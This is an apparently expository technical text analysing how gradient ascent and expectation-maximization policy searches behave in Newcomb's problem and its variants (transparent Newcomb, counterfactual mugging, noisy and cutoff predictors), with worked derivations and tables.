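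### Fixed points and speed

Neither version can move away from p = 0 or p = 1. EM only reweights histories that the current policy can produce, and if the agent always two-boxes, neither it nor its copy one-boxes in any of them. One-boxing therefore gets zero weight, and refitting returns p = 0. Likewise, refitting at p = 1 returns p = 1. Full EM that starts at exactly p = 0 stays there with a reward of 5. This is consistent with its guarantee, which is only that the reward will not fall.

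Small departures from these points have very different fates. The changes in p per update are

- full EM: +p(1 − p)/(2(1 + p));
- frozen-predictor EM: −p(1 − p)/(1 + p).

Full EM raises any p strictly between 0 and 1, so p = 0 is unstable. A tiny probability of one-boxing grows by about 50% per update. Near p = 1, the remaining probability of two-boxing shrinks by about a quarter per update. In frozen-predictor EM, p = 1 is unstable because a tiny probability of two-boxing grows by about 50% per update. Near p = 0, the search speeds up because the new p is roughly twice the square of the old one, which explains the sudden drop from 0.048 to 0.004 in the table.

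Under frozen-predictor EM, an agent that starts at p = 0.999 therefore falls below p = 0.5 after 16 updates, whereas ascent on the logistic parameter took about 200. These figures assume exact weights, and an agent that estimates the weights from samples might get stuck. If it plays 100 rounds per update at p = 0.999, there is a 90% chance that it never two-boxes in the first batch. Refitting then sets p to exactly 1, and the agent one-boxes forever. A full-EM search that starts at p = 0.001 has the same 90% chance of getting stuck at two-boxing, because it needs at least one round in which the copy one-boxes. In both cases the search ends at the wrong fixed point for its update rule because the sample lacked the rounds it needed.

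Both formulas are also gradient steps. The frozen-predictor change equals p(1 − p)/J(p) times the frozen-predictor gradient of −5. The full change equals p(1 − p)/(2J(p)) times the full gradient of +5. Furmston and Lever relate EM to natural gradient ascent, which divides the gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the probabilities respond to the parameter. One draw from the policy has Fisher information 1/(p(1 − p)) and two independent draws have twice as much, which is why full EM has the extra factor of 2. So in the Newcomb bandit, EM is exactly natural gradient ascent with a step size of 1/J(p).

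Because the update divides by J(p), the size of the prize affects the speed of the frozen-predictor search but not its direction. With the traditional $1,000,000 and $1,000, the first full update moves p from 0.5 to about 0.75. The first frozen-predictor update moves it only to 0.4995, because an extra $1,000 makes little difference to an average of $500,500. The frozen-predictor search would take roughly 700 updates to approach two-boxing, and someone who stopped it after 50 might conclude that it had settled on a mixed policy.

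### Running EM to the end before each new reading

So far the predictor has read the policy after every update. It could instead read the policy once, fill the box with the same probability q until EM converges, and then read the converged policy. Each EM run then takes place in an ordinary environment, so the standard M-step is correct for that run.

With q fixed, one-boxing has an average reward of 10q and two-boxing has 10q + 5. Each update multiplies the odds of one-boxing by 10q/(10q + 5). At q = 0.5 this factor is one half, so p goes from 0.5 to 0.333, 0.2, 0.111 and 0.059, and continues towards zero. As the theorem guarantees, the reward against the fixed predictor rises with each update, from 7.5 to 8.33, 9, 9.44 and 9.71, and approaches 10. When the predictor then reads the new policy, it leaves the box empty and the reward drops to 5.

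The next run starts from two-boxing against an empty box and changes nothing. From any starting point below p = 1, one complete run is enough to reach two-boxing. The higher the starting p, the more misleading the run: from p = 0.999, the expected reward climbs to nearly 15 before the predictor responds. Waiting longer between readings thus restores the steady improvement within each run but makes the eventual loss larger. The search ends where it ended before, because the M-step still contains no term for the effect of p on the next reading. (Repeated retraining in larger environments has the same structure.)

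### Exponential rewards and the taste for risk

Toussaint and colleagues also mention using the exponential of the reward, instead of the reward itself, as the probability of success. Control as inference uses this exponential, which is convenient for long problems because the exponential of a sum is a product. Abdolmaleki and colleagues start from exp(total reward/temperature), where the temperature is a positive number that sets how sharply the likelihood favors high rewards.

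Suppose the temperature is 5. The payoffs 10, 15, 0 and 5 become e², e³, 1 and e, or about 7.39, 20.09, 1 and 2.72. EM now maximizes the average of these numbers:

7.39p² + 20.09p(1 − p) + 1 · p(1 − p) + 2.72(1 − p)²,

which simplifies to 2.72 + 15.65p − 10.98p². The maximum is at p = 15.65/21.96, or about 0.713. Full EM moves from 0.5 to 0.575, 0.621 and 0.650, and stops near 0.713. It includes the predictor correctly and its objective rises at every update, yet the agent still two-boxes more than a quarter of the time. Its average reward is 8.56, compared with 10 for one-boxing.

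This happens because of the largest payoff, 15, which an agent gets only if it two-boxes when the predictor expected one-boxing, and an agent with a deterministic policy never does. At p = 0.713, the agent has a 20.5% chance of getting 15 and an equal chance of getting nothing. Compared with a certain 10, the good outcome gains 5 and the bad one loses 10, so an expected-reward maximizer would reject the gamble. After exponentiation, the gain is 12.7 and the loss is only 6.4, so the gamble becomes favorable.

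Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *VIREL*, describe this as a general weakness of a family of EM methods whose objective reduces the influence of large negative rewards and so encourages risk-seeking policies. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) notes that the log-likelihood corresponds directly to the cost for a single history, but not after averaging over histories, so the policy with the highest likelihood need not have the lowest expected cost. In the Newcomb bandit, each of the two deterministic policies has a guaranteed payoff, so the exponential objective correctly ranks one-boxing above two-boxing and misranks only the policies that randomize.

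Where full EM stops depends on the temperature. With b = e^(5/temperature), the slope of the exponential objective at p = 1 is −(b − 1)(b² − b − 1), which is positive only if b is below the golden ratio, about 1.618. Full EM therefore reaches p = 1 at temperatures above about 10.4 and stops short at lower ones. At a temperature of 1 it stops at p = 0.503, with an average reward of 7.52. As the temperature approaches zero, maximizing the objective amounts to maximizing the probability of getting 15, which is p(1 − p) and peaks at p = 0.5.

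When the predictor is frozen, even a risk-seeking agent learns to two-box. The exponential of the payoff is the product of a prediction factor and an action factor, and the prediction factor cancels out of the agent's update. Each update therefore divides the odds of one-boxing by b. At a temperature of 5, b equals e, and the probability of one-boxing, p, falls from 0.5 to 0.269, 0.119 and 0.047.

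MPO follows the same path, if one ignores its limits on how far each update may move the policy. Its E-step averages each action's reward over what the environment might do, then exponentiates, so it reweights the actions but not the environment's probabilities. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also presents EM in this form. Averaging first avoids unfounded optimism about chance events, but it also removes the evidence that full EM relies on, because the M-step can learn from the prediction only if the E-step has weighted the prediction by reward. If only the predictor's term were added to MPO's M-step, the weighted histories would still show a full box half the time at p = 0.5. The refitted p would be the average of 0.269 and 0.5, or 0.384, so the search would still move toward two-boxing, but more slowly.

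### EM as policy iteration

Policy iteration solves a Markov decision process by calculating the value of each action in each state, assuming that the agent follows its current policy afterwards, and then switching to the best action in every state. Toussaint and colleagues prove that EM makes the same policy updates when it uses exact inference and a greedy M-step. The E-step yields the action values, up to a constant factor. The greedy M-step then puts all the probability on the action with the highest value, while the standard M-step multiplies each action's old probability by its value and rescales the results to sum to 1. Repeating the standard M-step without recalculating the values leads to the same policy as the greedy one.

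In the Newcomb bandit, the values under the current policy are 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. At p = 0.5 these are 5 and 10, so the standard M-step, which is the frozen-predictor update, gives one-boxing a new probability of 0.5 × 5/(0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10) = 1/3. Frozen-predictor EM is thus a gradual form of policy iteration, and the greedy version reaches p = 0 in one update. When the predictor stays fixed until EM converges, the action values don't change, so the complete run described earlier amounts to one greedy step.

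The greedy version moves away even from p = 1, which is a fixed point of the standard version. Policy iteration can assign a value to an action that the agent never takes, so it compares 10 for one-boxing with 15 for two-boxing and switches to two-boxing. The predictor then predicts two-boxing, and the values fall to 0 and 5, so two-boxing remains the better action. In an ordinary Markov decision process, policy iteration always reaches the best policy, which is a stronger guarantee than EM has in general, but here its only fixed point is the policy with the lowest expected reward.

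In *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (2021), Baioumy, Lacerda and colleagues extend the equivalence to problems whose length is unknown in advance. They recommend computing a policy only once when the costs and transitions are static, as in chess, where the rules do not change during a game. If the environment changes occasionally, they suggest that the agent may compute a new policy after the change. This is sensible when the change comes from outside, but in Newcomb's problem the new policy causes the change, and recomputing after each one leads to two-boxing.

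Full EM has no such equivalent. Action values describe what happens when the agent deviates once while the environment keeps responding to its old policy, and by that measure two-boxing is better by 5 at every p. Only the weights on the prediction favor one-boxing, and policy iteration never uses them to choose an action. EM can refit more than action probabilities. For agents with memory, Toussaint and colleagues also refit the probabilities of the initial memory state and of later changes to it, and they know of no greedy M-step that works well in that case. Refitting the prediction in the Newcomb bandit is like refitting an initial memory state, except that the same p must also be the probability of the agent's action. If the prediction had its own parameter, the first update from 0.5 would set it to 5/6 and the action's parameter to 1/3, as though the agent could show the predictor one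 policy and follow another.

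## Transparent Newcomb and commitments made before the box is seen

In the transparent Newcomb problem, both boxes are see-through, so the agent knows whether the large box is full before it chooses. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, trace the variant to the philosophers Gibbard and Harper, while Yudkowsky and Soares credit their version to a 2006 book by Drescher. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, as in the original problem, but here evidential decision theory does too. An agent that can see the million learns nothing about the box from its choice, so it has no evidential reason to leave the $1,000 behind. A search that sets the policy before the predictor reads it can still favor one-boxing, but it has to account for the fact that the agent may respond differently to a full box and an empty one.

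### Two responses and what the predictor reads

The policy now needs two parameters, the probability f that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box and the probability e that it one-boxes on seeing an empty one. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that this gives four deterministic policies instead of two.

A predictor that fills the large box whenever it expects one-boxing will always be wrong about an agent that two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty (f = 0, e = 1). The predictor could fill the box half the time, to match how often the agent one-boxes, but every prediction would still be wrong. An agent that does the opposite (f = 1, e = 0) makes every prediction come true, so the predictor's rule doesn't determine whether the box is full.

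According to MacDermott and colleagues, one philosopher avoids the problem by banning policies that falsify the prediction. They prefer Drescher's solution, in which the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. More generally, they recommend that a prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, which maps observations to actions, rather than on the decision itself. The predictor used here is designed this way. It runs one copy of the agent's program, shows the copy a full box, and fills the real box if the copy one-boxes. The real box is therefore full with probability f, and e has no effect on the prediction.

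### The objective and its slopes

As before, M is the prize in the large box and K the sum in the small one. With probability f the large box is full, and the agent collects M, plus K if it takes both boxes. With probability 1 − f the large box is empty, and the agent collects K only if it two-boxes. The expected reward is

J(f, e) = f[M + K(1 − f)] + (1 − f)K(1 − e) = Mf + K(1 − f)(1 + f − e).

An agent with f = 1 earns M whatever its e. With f = 0, it earns K if e = 0 and nothing if e = 1. The full gradient has one component for each parameter:

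∂J/∂f = M + K(e − 2f),

∂J/∂e = −K(1 − f).

Let q again be the probability that the predictor fills the box. The expected reward is q[M + K(1 − f)] + (1 − q)K(1 − e). If q stays fixed during the update, the slopes are −Kq in f and −K(1 − q) in e. Setting q to its current value, f, gives the frozen-predictor gradient, with components −Kf in f and −K(1 − f) in e. Adding the slope in q, M + K(e − f), to −Kf gives the full slope in f. The slope in e is the same in both gradients because the predictor never tests the agent's response to an empty box.

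The full slope in f has a minimum of M − 2K, at f = 1 and e = 0. If M is at least 2K, the slope is never negative, and the search ends with an agent that one-boxes on a full box. With the frozen predictor, neither slope is ever positive, so both responses move toward two-boxing. The table shows both searches starting from f = e = 0.5, with M = 10, K = 5 and a step size of 0.02.

| Update | Full gradient: f | e | J | Frozen predictor: f | e | J |
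|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 8.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 9.24 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 7.05 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 9.61 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 9.82 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.83 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 9.95 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 6.80 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 10.00 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 6.81 |

The frozen-predictor search takes a less direct route than in the standard problem. Its reward falls to 6.80, recovers to 6.92 at the eighth update as e reaches zero, and then declines toward 5. The recovery reflects a real improvement, because an agent that faces an empty box should take the small sum. But each update also cuts f by a tenth, and after 50 updates the box is full only about 0.3% of the time. The decline in f slows because the agent can adjust its response to a full box only in rounds where it sees one.

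### The untrained response to an empty box

The full-gradient search in the table stops at e = 0.37, so if that agent ever saw an empty box, it would take only that box 37% of the time and receive nothing. It still earns the maximum reward of 10 because a perfect predictor never shows it an empty box. As f approaches 1, the slope −K(1 − f) approaches zero, and the search stops correcting e.

The final value of e therefore depends on where the search began. From f = e = 0.9, a single update raises f to 1 and lowers e only to 0.89. Two agents with identical training rewards can respond very differently to an empty box, and further training against the same predictor will not distinguish them.

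The neglected response matters if the predictor makes mistakes. In the transparent version, an agent wrongly shown an empty box can still take the $1,000, which *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, a 2020 simulation study, counts as an advantage. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent committed to one-boxing when the box is full averages $990,010 against a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The last $10 comes from the 1% of rounds in which the box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000, so only an agent with e = 0 would collect all of it.

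### When a mixture beats one-boxing

In the standard problem, one-boxing was the best policy whenever M exceeded K, but here a policy that randomizes does better if M is between K and 2K. Take an agent with f = 1 and e = 0, and lower f by 0.01. In one round out of a hundred, the predictor now leaves the box empty, and the agent gets K instead of M. In roughly one other round out of a hundred, the box is full and the agent takes both, gaining an extra K. The change costs 0.01 × (M − K) and gains about 0.01 × K, so it raises the expected payoff if M is less than 2K.

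With e = 0, the objective becomes J = K + Mf − Kf², which peaks at f = M/(2K). For M = 6 and K = 5, the peak is at f = 0.6. An agent with this policy sees a full box and takes only that box in 36% of rounds, earning 6. In 24% it sees a full box and takes both boxes, earning 11, and in the remaining 40% it sees an empty box and earns 5. The average is 2.16 + 2.64 + 2 = 6.8, compared with 6 for an agent that always one-boxes on a full box.

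A full-gradient search from f = e = 0.5 finds this mixture, but one that starts elsewhere may miss it. At f = 1, the slope in f is M + K(e − 2), which for these payoffs is positive when e exceeds 0.8. A search that starts at f = 0.9 and e = 1, with the same step size of 0.02, reaches f = 1 after four updates, when e is still 0.98. The slope in e is then zero and the slope in f is still positive, so the search stays there with a reward of 6. It misses the mixture's additional reward of 0.8 because its agent would leave the small sum behind on seeing an empty box, so an empty box is worth less to the agent than it could be.

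The mixture also depends on the predictor's copy and the agent drawing separate random numbers. If they shared a random seed, the box would be full exactly when the agent would one-box on seeing it full, so the agent would never collect M + K. The objective would be Mf + K(1 − f)(1 − e), and f = 1 would be best whenever M exceeded K. The issue seldom arises in the philosophical literature because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, decision theorists usually consider only deterministic policies.

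### One round of expectation-maximization

This example reuses the 400 rounds from the standard problem, with M = 10, K = 5 and f = e = 0.5. The agent still earns 1,000 from taking only the large box when it is full, 1,500 from taking both when the large one is full and 500 from taking both when it is empty. But the refitting step must now group the actions by whether the agent saw the large box full or empty.

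Frozen-predictor EM refits each parameter to the agent's own actions. Rounds with a full box produced a total reward of 2,500, of which 1,000 came from one-boxing, so the new f is 1,000/2,500 = 0.4. Rounds with an empty box produced 500, all from two-boxing, so the new e is 0.

Full EM also counts what the copy did. The predictor showed the copy a full box in all 400 rounds, so the copy's actions are draws from f, and one-boxing by the copy accounts for 2,500 of the 3,000 earned. Adding the agent's own 1,000 out of 2,500 gives

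f = (2,500 + 1,000)/(3,000 + 2,500) = 7/11, or about 0.636.

The new e is again 0. Both versions of EM thus settle the response to an empty box in one update, whereas gradient ascent left it unfinished. One-boxing next to an empty box earns exactly nothing, so it receives no weight. (If f is already 1, there are no rounds with an empty box, and EM has no basis for refitting e either.)

Once e is 0, the objective for these payoffs is 10 − 5(1 − f)². Repeating the updates gives the following results.

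| Update | Full EM: f | J | Frozen-predictor EM: f | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.50 | 0.500 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 9.34 | 0.400 | 8.20 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 9.51 | 0.308 | 7.60 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 9.62 | 0.229 | 7.02 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 9.70 | 0.165 | 6.51 |
| 5 | 0.780 | 9.76 | 0.116 | 6.10 |
| 10 | 0.856 | 9.90 | 0.017 | 5.17 |

The first frozen-predictor update moves f in the wrong direction but still raises the reward from 7.5 to 8.2, because the improvement in e is worth more than the loss from the predictor's response. Somebody who checked the reward after one update would conclude that the method was working, and the reward is still above its starting level after two. After that, changing e gains nothing more, and each update multiplies the odds of one-boxing on a full box by 10/15.

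Full EM slows down near f = 1 because M is exactly 2K here, so the slope of expected payoff with respect to f falls to zero as f approaches 1. With the traditional payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, each update would roughly halve the remaining probability of two-boxing when the box is full.

### Leaving visible money behind

The full gradient produces an agent that can see $1,001,000 in the two boxes and takes only $1,000,000, which many people find absurd.

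*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2019) uses a game show to illustrate the absurdity of leaving visible money behind. Contestants see two transparent cups and may take the left one or both. The right cup always holds $10, and the left holds $100 only if the predictor expected the contestant to leave the right one. A contestant called Fred sees that both cups are full and takes only the $100. Another contestant, Erica, is a committed one-boxer in the standard problem. She sees that her left cup is empty and goes home with less than Fred, but she still agrees that he should have taken the extra $10. In her view, comparing winnings is fair only between people who face the same choice with the same evidence, which she and Fred did not.

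In the cups example, the slope at f = 1 with the predictor held fixed is −10, which matches the 10 that Fred left behind. The full slope, which includes the predictor's response to f, is at least 100 − 20 = +80. In the standard problem, Erica lets the prediction vary with the choice, while Chloe, a two-boxer, holds it fixed. Once the contents are visible, Erica conditions on them and takes both boxes, as Chloe does.

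Wells generalizes the objection in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. He imagines an agent who looks into the box and one-boxes regardless of what it finds, and he calls this behavior insane. Such agents get rich, but Wells attributes their wealth to the opportunities the predictor gives them. In his second example, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people also happened to one-box, they would be richer than everyone else, but one-boxing would still be a mistake.

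This is a good argument against inferring that an action is rational from the wealth of those who take it, but it is weaker against a search over policies. Eye color, like the lesion in the smoking problem, does not depend on the policy, so in the blue-eyes example the full gradient also leads to two-boxing. In transparent Newcomb, however, raising f before the predictor reads it changes how often the box is full, so the search creates the opportunities that Wells says the agent merely receives. But Wells is judging the choice of someone already facing the box.

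### Updateless and functional decision theory

Some decision theorists hold that the person facing the box should still follow the best policy. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it chooses a whole decision rule and evaluates that rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed. They take the idea from a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. J(f, e) is an updateless objective because it averages over full and empty boxes, and f determines how often each occurs.

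Conditioning on the observation gives different slopes. Once the agent sees a full box, its expected reward is M + K(1 − f), which falls by K as f goes from 0 to 1. Once it sees an empty box, the expected reward is K(1 − e), which falls by K as e goes from 0 to 1. The frozen-predictor gradient consists of these two slopes of −K, weighted by f and 1 − f, the current frequencies of the two observations. It therefore gives the advice of an agent that updates on what it sees, although the program computing it never sees a box. (An agent that learns a separate value for each action in each situation faces the same difference of K.)

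MacDermott and colleagues stress that choosing a rule instead of an action isn't enough to produce one-boxing if the agent still conditions on what it sees. They compare updateful and updateless versions of evidential, causal and functional decision theory. In transparent Newcomb, all three updateful versions lead to two-boxing and all three updateless versions lead to one-boxing. Updateless causal decision theory needs no unusual view of causation to get this result, because the agent's policy causally influences the prediction.

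Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, reaches one-boxing by slightly different reasoning. An agent that sees a full box considers what would follow if its decision function gave a different answer to the input "full box". The predictor relies on that answer, so the agent reasons that if the function had returned two-boxing, the box would probably have been empty. It treats its response to an empty box as a given probability e, not as part of the decision. With a perfect predictor, the agent compares J(1, e) = M with J(0, e) = K(1 − e), and one-boxing is better for any e as long as M exceeds K.

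Yudkowsky and Soares support this answer by comparing the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which an agent is dying in the desert. A driver skilled at detecting lies will rescue it only if she expects it to pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, the agent has nothing to gain by paying. Many people think it should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent and that intuitions differ only because of the framing. The algebra supports the equivalence. If f is the probability of paying and the driver's prediction is a separate draw from the same policy, the expected value is f(M − Kf) = Mf − Kf². Transparent Newcomb with e = 0 has the same objective plus a constant K, the small sum that an agent collects next to an empty box. A hitchhiker left in the desert receives no such sum and has no choice to make, so the hitchhiker problem has no counterpart to e.

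They also argue from the value of information. Seeing the contents turns an evidential agent into a two-boxer, so the agent would pay to wear a blindfold. Wells calculates that an agent who believes the predictor is 90% reliable would pay up to $799,000. A search on the full gradient doesn't have this problem. Any policy from the standard problem is still available, because an agent can ignore what it sees by setting f = e = p, which reduces the objective to Mp + K(1 − p), as before. The best policy when the agent sees the box is therefore at least as good as the best one when it doesn't, and sometimes better. For M = 6 and K = 5, seeing the box raises the maximum from 6 to 6.8.

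Yudkowsky and Soares note that in transparent Newcomb, both evidential and causal agents would commit to one-boxing before the prediction. Whether that commitment makes the later act rational is as disputed as in the standard problem. The gradients don't settle the dispute, but if an agent keeps learning from the frozen-predictor gradient after a full-gradient search has set f to 1, the slope of −K will start to undo the commitment.

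### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, an agent that honors the commitment ends up with the million. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) removes that reward. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, when paying can no longer gain it anything.

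Let g be the probability that the agent pays when asked. Half the time it loses $100 with probability g, and half the time it receives $10,000 with probability g, so

J(g) = 0.5 × 10,000g − 0.5 × 100g = 4,950g.

The full gradient is +4,950, and the search ends at g = 1. If the search holds Omega's prediction fixed, the prize becomes a constant and only the payment contributes to the gradient, which is then −50. This is half the −100 that an agent calculates after seeing tails, because tails comes up half the time.

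A single EM round shows the same division. This example adds 100 to every payoff because the method can't use negative rewards. At g = 0.5, four histories are equally likely: the agent is asked and pays (0), is asked and refuses (100), wins the prize (10,100), or misses the prize because Omega predicted refusal (100). Frozen-predictor EM uses only the histories in which Omega asks. All the reward in those histories comes from refusing, so g drops to 0. Full EM also counts Omega's predictions as draws from g, which raises g to 10,100/10,300, or about 0.98.

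Unlike f in transparent Newcomb, g does not affect what the agent observes. The coin lands tails half the time under every policy, and each time it does, an agent with g = 1 loses $100. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that the agent should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory, but should pay under updateless decision theory because the decision also influences what happens on heads. It adds that paying is easier to defend when the game is repeated, since paying now improves the chance of a prize in the next round. Nesov rules out repetition by making the offer unique.

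He also observes that an explicit commitment isn't possible, because the agent hears of the game too late to make one. A training process can supply the missing commitment, but only if its objective includes the game. A commenter on Nesov's post shows how much depends on this by inventing No-mega, a predictor that pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose that a fraction r of the games in training involve No-mega and the rest involve Omega. The full gradient becomes

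4,950(1 − r) − 10,000r = 4,950 − 14,950r,

which is positive only if r is below about 0.33. For a search, r is simply a property of the training games. An agent that has to work out the best policy for itself needs a probability for each predictor, and the commenters disagree about whether it should use the one it held before it met Omega or the one it holds now.

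## Predictors that make errors or apply a cutoff

So far, the probability of a full box has exactly matched the agent's probability of one-boxing. A predictor could also misread the policy, or turn the probability it reads into a firm yes or no. Either way, the predictor has a response curve q(p), the probability that it fills the opaque box when the agent one-boxes with probability p. In the standard problem, the objective becomes

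J(p) = Mq(p) + K(1 − p).

The full gradient is M times the slope of the response curve, minus K. The frozen-predictor gradient is −K for every curve. Sjölander works out the best policies for a general curve. One-boxing is best if the slope is above K/M everywhere, and two-boxing is best if it is below K/M everywhere. Otherwise, the best policy may be a mixture at a point where the slope equals K/M.

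### A predictor with accuracy α

Aryal and colleagues (2026) ran a small Newcomb experiment with an imperfect predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and it predicts one-boxing with probability

q(p) = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

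A predictor would behave this way if it ran one copy of the agent and reversed the copy's answer with probability 1 − α. At α = 1 the formula gives p, and at α = 0.5 it gives 0.5 for every policy. Substituting it into the objective gives

J(p) = 10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = (11 − 10α) + (20α − 11)p.

| Accuracy α | Reward for two-boxing | Reward for one-boxing | Full gradient | Frozen-predictor gradient |
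|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.60 | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 7.5 | +4 | −1 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 9.0 | +7 | −1 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 | +9 | −1 |

The full gradient changes sign at a predictor accuracy of α = 0.55, where every policy earns 5.5. The simulated agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at the same accuracy, and its average rewards over 1,000 episodes matched the calculated optimum.

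For general payoffs, one-boxing is better when M(2α − 1) exceeds K, or

α > 1/2 + K/(2M).

This gives thresholds of 0.55 for payoffs of 10 and 1, 0.5005 for the traditional $1,000,000 and $1,000, and 0.75 for the payoffs of 10 and 5 used in earlier sections. Neal obtains the first two for a predictor that predicts the action itself with accuracy R. The thresholds agree because both kinds of predictor produce the same J(p).

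The traditional threshold is so low that it conflicts with some people's intuitions. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, although one-boxing would then average $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. Neal suspects that many people would still take one box. Defenders of the usual argument from average returns tend to illustrate it with accuracies of 90% or 95%, but Neal points out that it applies equally well at 51%.

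One-boxing pays more on average when the predictor's rate of filling the box is higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers by more than K/M, so accuracy is also not quite the right quantity. Neal considers a predictor that is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. It fills the box for 20% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers, a difference of 0.1. One-boxing therefore averages $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000, even though a one-boxer usually leaves with nothing. Sjölander's comparison of decision theories uses the same test, in which the one-boxing theory performs better if adopting it raises the chance of a full box by more than K/M.

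### What the experiment tests

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. Such an agent can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. In the Newcomb experiment, the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues remark that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. When the set contains a single hypothesis, the worst-case value is the expected reward, so the worst-case rule does not explain why the agent one-boxes.

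The agent one-boxes because it calculates the expected reward J(p) for each value of p on a grid, with the predictor responding to that same p, and picks the value with the highest reward. The experiment therefore tests whether the program selects the right policy from a correct model, not whether an agent could discover the predictor's behavior from its rewards. The Newcomb results compare the simulated agent only with the optimum, so the paper's claim to outperform causal decision theory rests on an argument about what a causal agent would do.

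A LessWrong post, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, explains how the theory can represent a perfect predictor. The agent starts out completely uncertain about which policy the predictor has predicted. If it then acts against the prediction, the model treats this history as a logical contradiction, which contributes no loss. The worst case is therefore always a correct prediction. With losses scaled so that receiving $1,000,000 costs 0 and receiving $1,000 costs 1, one-boxing has a worst-case loss of 0 and two-boxing a worst-case loss of 1. The post adds that a learner with this model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing if it is to achieve low regret over repeated rounds. (Regret is the reward an agent misses compared with some standard, in this case the best policy.)

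### Errors in the search's own model

With the predictor frozen, the gradient is −1 at every accuracy in the table, so the search always leads to two-boxing. Two-boxing is the right answer when α is below 0.55. Above 0.55, it has a lower expected payoff than one-boxing, and the gap grows to 9 for a perfect predictor.

A search can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the policy's influence on the box. The search that adds the copy's score to the agent's own infers the copy's action from whether the box was full. If the predictor sometimes reverses the copy's answer, the box can be full even when the copy two-boxed. At α = 0.5, the box is full half the time for any policy, and two-boxing is better by 1. But a search that still treats each full box as a draw from p calculates a gradient of 5.5/p − 2, which is positive for every p, so it ends at one-boxing and earns 5 instead of 6.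 A search with access to the copy's actual action would estimate the gradient correctly without knowing α.

### A cutoff at one half

A predictor that can read p exactly but must commit to a single guess will be right most often if it names the likelier action. Suppose it fills the box whenever p is at least 1/2. With M = 10 and K = 5, the objective is

- J(p) = 5(1 − p) if p is below 1/2;
- J(p) = 10 + 5(1 − p) if p is 1/2 or more.

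The best policy is p = 1/2. The box is always full, the agent takes both boxes half the time, and the average reward is 12.5, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. With the traditional payoffs, the averages are $1,000,500 and $1,000,000.

The cutoff makes the predictor more accurate and easier to exploit. If an agent one-boxes with probability p = 0.8, a predictor that runs one copy of the agent is right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and the agent earns 9 on average. The cutoff predictor is right 80% of the time, but the agent earns 11 on average. Small changes in p no longer affect the prediction, so the agent can two-box in a fifth of all rounds without risking the large prize.

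The predictor's response curve has zero slope everywhere except at the cutoff, p = 1/2, where the slope is undefined. Differentiating through the predictor therefore gives the same gradient as freezing it, −5, everywhere except at the cutoff. Gradient ascent that starts at p = 0.9 with a step size of 0.02 lowers p by 0.1 per update. Over the first four updates, p falls to 0.5 and the reward rises steadily from 10.5 to 12.5, with no sign of the drop that follows. The next update takes p to 0.4, and the reward drops to 3. The gradient is still −5 there, so the search continues to p = 0, where the reward is 5.

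Nozick's rule, under which an agent who randomizes finds the box empty, is also a cutoff, at p = 1. Under this rule, an agent at p = 0.999 averages 0.005, while a pure one-boxer earns 10. The rule ensures that no mixture beats one-boxing, which is a reason to adopt it. But it also prevents gradient ascent from reaching one-boxing, because the gradient is −5 at every other policy.

### Smoothing the cutoff

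Whether errors smooth out a cutoff depends on where they occur. If the predictor reads p correctly but gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the expected reward still jumps at the cutoff, from 3.5 to 11.5, and the slope on either side is still −5. Errors in reading p can smooth out the jump, because they give a policy slightly below the cutoff some chance of passing. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a similar effect when people adjust their features to pass a classifier's threshold. Noise in their adjustments smooths out the discontinuities in the population's response, and as the noise shrinks, the response approaches what it would be without noise.

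A convenient smoothed cutoff is the logistic curve

q(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−20(p − 0.5))).

The curve's steepness is 20, which corresponds to a predictor whose reading of p has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.09. For M = 10 and K = 5, the full gradient is 200q(1 − q) − 5.

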